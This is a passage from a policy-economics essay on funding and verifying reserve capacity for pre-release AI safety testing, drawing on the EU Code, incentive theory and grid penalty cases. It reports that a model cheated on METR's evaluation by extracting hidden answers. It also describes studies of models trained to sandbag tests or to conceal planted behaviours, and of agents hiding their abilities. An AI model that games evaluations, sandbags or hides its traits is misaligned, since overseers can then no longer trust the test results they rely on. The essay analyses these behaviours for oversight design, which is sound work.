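The standard for passing may also be unclear. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* calls this circular, because OpenAI hasn't published the standard. If a company can set the standard after seeing the results, it can also decide then how much testing is enough, and it will seldom conclude that it tested too little.

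It also matters which event the testing gate blocks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* disputes whether Anthropic met a reporting duty under its own policy when it gave outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. More than 40 organisations joined in April 2026, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The post argues that the natural dividing line is between internal and external use. Without that line, a company with too few testers could begin with a "limited" release and finish the tests later.

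### Retesting after a change

Of the four rules, a duty to retest creates the least predictable demand for testing. Under such a duty, OpenAI could not have launched GPT-5.5 until someone had tested the final safeguards in a working configuration.

The duty to retest can discourage small fixes. Suppose each retest takes one team-week and costs $100,000, and engineers find four weaknesses in a month. Retesting each fix separately would cost $400,000, while retesting one combined update would cost $100,000. The developer will probably combine the fixes, leaving the first weakness open for most of the month. A sensible rule would let the developer fix an urgent weakness at once and finish the retest within a few days, but only a developer with spare testers could meet that deadline.

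### Who should control the reserve

Release managers and testing teams both have reasons to use up reserved testing capacity, so it is safer under the control of someone who doesn't have to meet a launch date or defend a testing budget.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a similar separation of duties. One way to meet its governance requirement is to have a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor risk management. That executive must not also run research or product development. The Code doesn't mention a testing reserve, but the same person could control one. She would need written rules for when testers can be released to other work, such as after the launch, so that she doesn't have to reargue the question each time.

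How testers are paid also affects how hard they look and what they look for. With a bonus of $5,000 for each confirmed jailbreak, a red teamer might find five minor ones in a week and earn $25,000. If she spent the week looking for a universal jailbreak instead, with a 10% chance of success, she would earn $500 on average. The bonus for a universal jailbreak would have to be $250,000 for the two to pay the same on average. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described in 1991 how strong rewards for the parts of a job that are easy to count draw effort away from the rest. Staff held in reserve for surprises produce nothing to count while they wait, so a salary suits them better than payment by results.

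Owning company stock can give a tester reasons both to report a flaw and to stay quiet about it. Suppose she owns $1 million in stock. If she reports a flaw that delays a launch and the price falls by 3%, she loses $30,000. If she doesn't report it, there may be a 20% chance that it comes out later and cuts the price by 15%, which also costs her $30,000 on average, so she has no financial reason to stay quiet. But if she can sell her shares before the flaw comes out, staying quiet costs her nothing. Testers who hold stock should therefore have to keep it for some years, or receive cash instead.

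Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8% on the day Amodei announced the postponed training run. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The Act gives little detail, so the Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to supply it. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act (CSET, 2025). Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

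Appendix 3 of the Code covers model evaluations and sets out what testers should get:

- **Staff.** Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. A doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work are examples of suitable qualifications. Staffing must be "adequate", without a number.
- **Access.** Where appropriate, testers get the model's chain of thought, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards.
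- **Compute.** Budgets must be large enough for long runs, for several runs at once and for re-runs.
- **Time.** Testers need enough of it to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods.

The allowance for re-runs comes closest to a reserve, because it provides compute for tests that fail or need repeating. It does not cover the people who would have to work out what went wrong.

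The Code's example of 20 business days is four weeks, which is long by industry standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers have documented. GPT-5's was apparently the longest among recent models at the time. METR got access on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, but its active work took only three weeks. The 10 to 14 days' notice that some outside evaluators describe would be at most half of the Code's figure. But that figure is an example, and a developer could argue that a familiar test on a familiar kind of model needs less time.

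Measure 4.2 of the Code also allows a company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add protections and assess the risks again. CSET observes that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable but has to set its criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch.

Measure 7.6 requires a new full assessment when a deliberate change after release seriously undermines the original case for safety. The company must finish the assessment before customers get the changed model. It may reuse earlier results that still apply, so a small correction need not mean repeating every test. The Code also calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, with deeper testing if these or an incident suggest a problem. These requirements create unplanned demand for testing, which reserved capacity would serve.

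Measure 8.2 asks a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and compute to the people who manage risk. In their reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, companies also have to describe the resources they gave their testers. A company could meet both requirements with a well-funded testing team that is fully booked for the next six months.

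Outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, time and resources, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and that the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. It also doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

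The exemption for failed searches is reasonable when the field has only a few dozen organisations. But it also relaxes the rule when many launches happen at once and evaluators are scarce. A developer that had paid to reserve evaluators would have to use them, while one that had reserved nobody might get the exemption. Regulators could avoid this by treating an early reservation as part of a proper search.

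Industry groups objected to outside testing while the Code was still a draft. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act by requiring external assessments. The objection has some basis, because Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it, and a recital mentions internal or external testing. The exemptions in the final text partly address the objection. Meta still refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral supported the Code.

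### Audit laws in the United States

An Illinois law will create demand for auditors. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from 1 January 2028.

The law's most useful feature for capacity may be the 18 months between signature and the first audits, which give audit firms time to hire and train people for demand they know is coming. But these people will be hired for scheduled audits, and the law doesn't pay for keeping any of them free for urgent tests. In the short run, the law could even reduce the supply of evaluators for urgent tests if they move into steadier audit work.

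Two California bills would have affected the supply of auditors. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some legal protection. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conduct and independence. Certification would have increased demand for auditors, while enrolment would have helped customers find them but made it somewhat harder to become one. Neither bill would have required anyone to hold spare capacity.

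The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside evaluators as part of its commitments under the Accord. If they are, the Accord has already led to real work. Apollo's six people working for four months amount to about 100 person-weeks, all assigned to agreed questions.

A legal duty to test may also change little for companies that test already. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's response to Amodei's proposals for legislation, says that the major laboratories already test their models before release, but that this doesn't give the tests any force. He wants Anthropic to explain how a law could do so. To encourage spare testing capacity, a law would have to block release until testing is finished, because a company that knows an unfinished test will delay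 its launch has a reason to keep testers available, whatever the law says about staffing.

### A fixed minimum or a payment

Lawmakers could also require the reserve itself. In the running example, a developer voluntarily holds 5 team-weeks, so a legal minimum of 5 or less would change nothing. A minimum of 9 would raise the reserve to the level that is best for everyone together. A standby payment of $80,000 per team-week would have the same effect, as long as the government knows that holding a team-week costs $100,000.

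In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which of the two does better when the government doesn't know the cost. In his simplest case:

advantage of a payment over a fixed amount = σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

Here σ is the typical size of the government's error about the cost of one more unit, *c* is how steeply that cost rises with each unit, and *b* is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. A payment is better than a fixed amount when *c* is larger than *b*, and worse when *c* is smaller.

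Say the true holding cost is either $80,000 or $120,000, with equal chances, and only the developer knows which.

| Holding cost per team-week | Held under a minimum of 9 | Total cost to everyone | Held with an $80,000 payment | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 9 | $770,000 | 10 | $800,000 |
| $120,000 | 9 | $1,130,000 | 8 | $1,160,000 |
| Average | 9 | $950,000 | 9 | $980,000 |

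The minimum is better by $30,000, which matches Weitzman's formula. Each extra team-week prevents $80,000 less harm to outsiders than the one before, so *b* is $80,000. The developer's net cost of adding a team-week rises by only $20,000 each time, so *c* is $20,000. Because this cost rises so slowly, a small error in the payment leads the developer to hold far too much or too little, and outsiders bear most of the consequences when it holds too little.

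A charge for each missing team-week would do slightly better than either. With a charge of $800,000, the developer would hold 9.2 team-weeks when holding is cheap and 8.8 when it is expensive, and the average total would be $948,000. The gain of only $2,000 over the minimum would disappear if the government overlooked even a modest number of shortfalls.

The minimum does worse when the government is unsure how much testing a developer needs. Suppose a small developer's unplanned work is equally likely to be any amount up to 2 team-weeks, with the same costs as in the running example. The best reserve for everyone is 1.8 team-weeks, at a total cost of $190,000. An $80,000 payment leads the developer to reserve exactly that amount, because the developer knows its own needs and stops adding capacity when the chance of running short falls to 10%. A minimum of 9 team-weeks would cost $900,000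 and always leave at least 7 of them idle.

A fixed minimum therefore suits an industry with a few large developers that have similar needs, where running short of testing capacity would do grave harm, while a payment suits a more varied industry. The government could try to combine the strengths of both by basing each developer's minimum on how much unplanned testing its past releases required, but developers would then have a reason to record less of it.

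## Rewarding safety headroom that outsiders cannot see

A legal minimum of 9 team-weeks, or a standby payment for each team-week, works only if someone can tell how many team-weeks a developer holds in reserve. Otherwise, a developer could hold 5, report 9, and look just like an honest company until something unexpected happened.

An outsider judging a developer's headroom would need to know whether its testers, chips and secure environments are available, how well they would work on an unfamiliar problem, and how much unplanned testing the model will need. The developer usually knows which testers are available, but it has a rougher idea of how good they are and often can't know how much testing a model needs until the results come in.

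### What a developer's records can prove

A staff roster is easy to provide but is weak evidence of spare testing capacity. An auditor can use it to check that the testers exist and have no formal project assignments. But testers who are listed as free may be informally helping colleagues, and a job title such as "virologist" doesn't show how well someone can test what a model knows about viruses.

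Compute logs are harder to fake, especially if an outside cloud company supplies them. An auditor could confirm from the logs that a thousand chips stood idle for a week, but not that anyone was free to use them.

Response times are better evidence because they come from real requests for testers. If a developer started work within a day on each of its last five surprises, it can evidently move people quickly. The auditor would still have to find out what those people were doing before, since a developer can also respond quickly by abandoning a planned test.

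A long record without shortfalls seems to be the most convincing evidence of headroom. In the running example, a developer with 5 team-weeks runs short in half of its releases, and one with 9 runs short in a tenth. The chance of four releases without a shortfall is about 6% with 5 team-weeks and 66% with 9. After seeing four such releases, an outsider who initially thought the two capacities equally likely could be 91% sure that the developer had 9 team-weeks.

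But outsiders mostly learn about shortfalls from the developer. If they hear of only one in four shortfalls, they can be only 61% sure after seeing the same clean record. A developer can also keep its record clean by not looking closely enough to notice that a test was missing.

### Three answers for one model

Testers can have good access, do the work and still not get a usable result. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding tools. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

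Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
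| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. After discarding the runs in which the model cheated, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Rerunning the same tasks for another month would probably not have helped much, because METR needed tasks on which the model couldn't or wouldn't cheat.

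METR still learned something about how the model behaves and concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But it based that conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A funder that paid for such an evaluation by the hour might not get the measurement it wanted, even if the evaluator worked every hour.

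### Why paying for hours can buy worse testing

Hours are attractive to a funder because it can count them, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show when it is better not to reward countable work at all. In their basic model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The employer pays:

wage = *β* + *α* × measured work

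Here *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the reward for each unit of measured work. How much the worker minds working depends only on total effort, and up to a certain point the worker doesn't mind working without a bonus.

If *α* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide their time as the employer asks. If *α* is even slightly above zero, only time on the measured task raises the worker's pay, so the worker spends all their time on it. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best with a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

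That is the extreme case, in which the tasks compete for every hour. More generally, the best reward is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂) / (1 + *k*)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. The term *k* grows with the error in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. If the measurement is perfect, *k* is zero. In that case, if a measured hour is worth $100, an unmeasured hour is worth $150, and nothing is displaced, the best reward is $100 an hour. If each measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward falls to $25, and if it displaces two thirds of an hour, the best reward is zero.

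Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for the model in fast food. The owner of a franchised restaurant keeps at least 90% of its sales revenue after royalties, while the manager of a similar restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit bonus. The chain wants its managers to look after the long-term value of the restaurant, which is hard to measure. Other theories might also explain this difference in pay.

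A funder can count the testers on standby in a testing reserve but can't measure their skill at problems nobody has listed. Suppose a proper team costs the developer $100,000 per team-week, while a less experienced team costs $50,000 and does half as much. If the funder can't tell them apart, it pays $80,000 per team-week for either, for up to 9 team-weeks. The developer then makes $30,000 per team-week on the less experienced team and loses $20,000 on the proper one, before counting the value of their work to the developer.

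The developer's best choice is one proper team-week and eight weak ones, which together do the work of five proper team-weeks. It would have held that much without any payment, so although every tester on the roster is real, the funder has spent $720,000 and gained no extra testing capacity.

Paying a flat sum wouldn't solve this, because the developer would take the money and still hold 5 team-weeks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others, with stronger rewards for the first group. A funder could therefore pay by results for replaying known jailbreaks, and separately pay the salaries of a small team that handles surprises. An independent body would choose the team's members for their skill.

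### Checking claims with call tests

A funder can also check claims with call tests, which are unannounced demands to use the capacity that someone claims to hold. Suppose first that nobody checks. The developer claims 9 team-weeks and collects 9 × $80,000 = $720,000, but its payment doesn't depend on how many it actually holds, so it holds 5. Its net cost is $30,000, compared with $190,000 if it held 9. Lying saves it $160,000 and raises the expected harm to outsiders from $40,000 to $1 million.

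Now suppose each release has a 10% chance of a call test, with a penalty of $800,000 for each claimed team-week that is missing. The expected penalty for each one is:

0.1 × 800,000 = $80,000

A real team-week therefore leaves the developer $80,000 better off than an empty claim does. This creates the same incentive as a standby payment paid only for real team-weeks, so the developer again holds 9 team-weeks.

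| Team-weeks held, with 9 claimed | Standby payment | Expected penalty | Holding and shortfall costs | Net cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, without call tests | $720,000 | $0 | $750,000 | $30,000 |
| 5, with call tests | $720,000 | $320,000 | $750,000 | $350,000 |
| 9, with call tests | $720,000 | $0 | $910,000 | $190,000 |

Tests make mistakes too. Suppose real capacity wrongly fails 5% of call tests, perhaps because a login stops working that day, while missing capacity always fails. A real team-week then avoids the penalty in only 95% of tests, so the penalty has to satisfy:

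0.1 × 0.95 × penalty = 80,000

The penalty would need to be about $842,000. At that level, an honest developer expects to pay about $4,200 per team-week in undeserved penalties, or $38,000 for all nine. If it can choose how much to claim, it will claim and hold about 8.8 team-weeks instead of 9. The funder can correct this by raising the standby payment by $4,200. With that increase, an empty claim would break even on average, so a careful funder would make the penalty somewhat larger still.

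These penalties deter only a developer that can pay them. The penalty for four missing team-weeks would be $3.2 million, which is little for OpenAI but possibly more than a start-up has. If a developer can lose at most $1 million, claiming 9 team-weeks while holding 5 adds only $100,000 to its expected costs. Lying would cost $130,000 in total, compared with $190,000 for honesty. To make lying cost more than honesty, the funder could demand a deposit of more than $1.6 million before accepting the claim, or run call tests on more than 16% of releases.

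Advance warning can defeat the test completely. With a week's notice, a developer could borrow testers from other projects for a day or two. If borrowing them costs $20,000 per missing team-week, a 10% chance of a test adds only $2,000 to the developer's expected cost for each team-week it claims but does not hold. The developer would hold 5.1 team-weeks and pass every test.

Even without warning, a developer could pass a call test by borrowing staff who can switch quickly from other work. Safety headroom excludes any testing that displaces planned work, so the inspector would have to check that the developer's other tests stayed on schedule. Keeping the reserve at work for a week or more would also make borrowing harder to sustain. If two developers list the same outside evaluator, the inspector could test both developers at once to see whether the evaluator can serve both. The inspector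 could make a long call test useful by giving the testers an open question about the coming release.

### Power plants in a winter storm

Nobody appears to have tried this with AI testers, but electricity grid operators have tried something close. PJM, a US grid operator that pays power plants to be available, introduced tougher penalty rules in 2016 after a severe cold spell in 2014. It first applied them widely during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, according to the American Public Power Association.

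Before the storm, 99% of plant owners had confirmed completing a winter checklist. But at the worst point, 24% of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly unavailable, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The rate in the earlier cold spell had been 22%. The penalties hadn't made the plants reliable, though the failures might have been worse without them. PJM narrowly avoided cutting off customers.

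PJM also pays some customers to use less electricity in an emergency. On 23 December, the companies that manage these customers estimated that they could cut their use by 4,336 megawatts. PJM later calculated that they had cut it by about 1,100, roughly a quarter of the estimate. These cuts resemble safety headroom because nobody can see them until PJM asks for them.

The storm also provides some support for call tests. Of the generating units that hadn't run in the previous four weeks, 70.5% broke down or were otherwise unavailable at some point. Units that had run recently did better, though this comparison probably overstates the benefit of practice, since plants that seldom run may be older or less reliable to begin with. PJM had recommended a practice run for plants idle for eight weeks, and it concluded that it should consider making these runs compulsory.

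Penalties came to about $1.8 billion for roughly 750 plants and other suppliers. Utility Dive reported that this was 83% of what they earned for being available that year. Many challenged the penalties. One generating company, Nautilus Power, argued that PJM hadn't given it enough notice to buy gas, RTO Insider reported. PJM agreed to reduce the penalties by 31.7%, and the federal regulator later approved a settlement with 81 other parties that resolved all the complaints (PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info*).

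A funder of AI testers should expect similar disputes. If a developer expects the same discount on an $800,000 penalty, it will expect to pay about $546,000 for each missing team-week and will hold 7.7 team-weeks instead of 9. The funder would have to set the penalty at about $1.17 million to get the developer to hold 9. It could avoid some disputes by stating in the contract how much notice it will give. A day's notice would be enough to arrange access to a model but probably not to assemble a team from other projects.

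### Drills with planted flaws

A call test shows that testers are available, but they may still be bad at finding flaws. An inspector can test their skill by giving them a model with a known flaw and seeing whether they find it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a drill in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which had been trained to underperform on certain tests. Another team of the same size had to identify those two without wrongly flagging the other three.

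The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first round, or about four weeks' work for one person. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they declared fit for release was sandbagging. In the second round they had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

Lack of time explains part of this. The investigators never applied their best method to one of the harmless models, or to the test on which the other sandbagging model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that the investigators would probably have classified both models correctly if they had. But the first round went badly mainly because the team relied on methods that didn't work. A call test that checked only whether skilled people turned up would not have revealed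 that problem.

One team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The flaws were also deliberate, and accidental flaws may be easier or harder to find.

An automated drill allows many more attempts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

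With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and another lowered it to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator, which used them too little or couldn't pick that evidence out. A funder therefore can't judge a testing team by the tools it owns. The success rate with the best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models, so a funder can learn little from a score without knowing how hard the drill was.

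Drill results depend too much on luck to be a good basis for penalties. Suppose each real team-week finds the planted flaw 58% of the time, the same rate as the best investigator, and a missing team-week never does. With a 10% chance of a drill, the penalty for failing would have to be about $1.4 million to deter developers from claiming capacity they don't have. An honest developer would then expect to lose about $58,000 of its $80,000 standby payment per team-week through bad luck. Drills are more useful for comparing methods, or for deciding which evaluators to fund after many attempts.

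### Menus that reveal private information

The funder could offer the developer a choice of contracts and learn what the developer knows from the one it picks. So far the funder has had to find this out itself.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for rules about how models behave. Companies pay a fee to enter a market and choose from a menu of licences. How much a company can earn under each licence depends on how its model does in the regulator's tests. A well-designed menu has at least one profitable licence for each compliant provider, and none that would let the provider of a non-compliant model expect to recover the fee. Companies with non-compliant models then choose to stay out.

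In one of the experiments, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds. The fee was 15, and a licence could pay at most 250. The classifier that often relied on the background instead of the bird never earned back its fee. The other relied on the background less, and its licence eventually reached the maximum.

Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists only if two conditions hold. First, if two patterns of test results both break the rule, any random mixture of them must break it too. Otherwise a company could pass by switching between two bad models. Second, the set of failing patterns must include its own boundary.

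The condition implies that a rule for spot checks on a testing reserve should count only the checks in which testers and chips are free at the same time. Suppose a rule instead requires testers to be free in more than 40% of checks and, separately, chips to be free in more than 40%. A developer that always has free testers but never free chips fails, as does one that always has free chips but never free testers. But a developer that alternates at random between these two arrangements has each free half the time, so it passes even though it could never have run a test.

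A menu can also reveal how much testing a developer expects to need. Suppose a funder offers $720,000 for holding 9 team-weeks in reserve or $144,000 for holding 1.8. A large developer may need up to 10 team-weeks of unplanned testing, and a small one up to 2.

| Developer | Net cost with the large contract | Net cost with the small contract |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $190,000 | $606,000 |
| Small | $180,000 | $38,000 |

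Each developer prefers the contract that suits it, so the funder doesn't have to know which is which. But this works only if the funder can check that the team-weeks exist. Without call tests, both developers would take the $720,000. The funder also can't use a menu to learn what the developer itself doesn't know, and nobody can forecast some of the most important surprises.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which AI agents can hide abilities they have but can't fake ones they lack. Developers are in much the same position if a call test requires real work, since they can make free testers look busy but can't get work out of testers they don't have. Passing such a test is therefore stronger evidence that a developer has free testers than failing it is that the developer has none.

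In one of the paper's examples, a designer decides how much freedom to give an agent after testing it. The designer does as well as if it knew everything about the agents when more capable agents have aims closer to its own, but asking agents to reveal their abilities is futile when more capable agents have aims further from its own. A regulator could create a similar problem by assigning extra compulsory tests to any developer with spare testers, because the developers with the most headroom would then have the most reason to hide it.

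### What someone has to observe

The table ranks the main instruments from least to most demanding, based on what an outsider would have to observe. The order is a judgement, and the instruments in the middle rows are nearly tied.

| Instrument | What someone must observe | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testers employed by an outside body | Its own staff's free time, and how quickly the developer gives them access | The testers may not know the developer's systems |
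| Release gate with a fixed list of tests | Whether the developer has finished the listed tests | The list leaves out surprises |
| Standby payment or legal minimum, with call tests | Whether claimed capacity starts work while planned tests continue | Borrowed or unskilled staff |
| Menu of contracts | The same, while the developer must know its own needs | Surprises that nobody foresaw |
| Payment for drill results | How often testers find planted flaws | Luck, and flaws unlike real ones |
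| Shortfall charge | Which tests a model needed but didn't get | The developer stops reporting gaps |

The shortfall charge did slightly better than a fixed minimum or a standby payment when the regulator could see every shortfall, but shortfalls are the hardest thing to observe. Using testers employed by an outside body largely avoids false claims, because whoever pays them can see whether they are busy. These testers suit work that needs little inside knowledge. For work that only a developer's own staff can do, the funder would have to rely on call tests.

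A release gate could also cover surprises if an inspector could add tests after a worrying result. The developer would then have a reason to keep testers free, and nobody would need to check how many were free. But the inspector would have to decide how much more testing the model needed as the launch date approached, while relying mainly on the developer's staff for advice.
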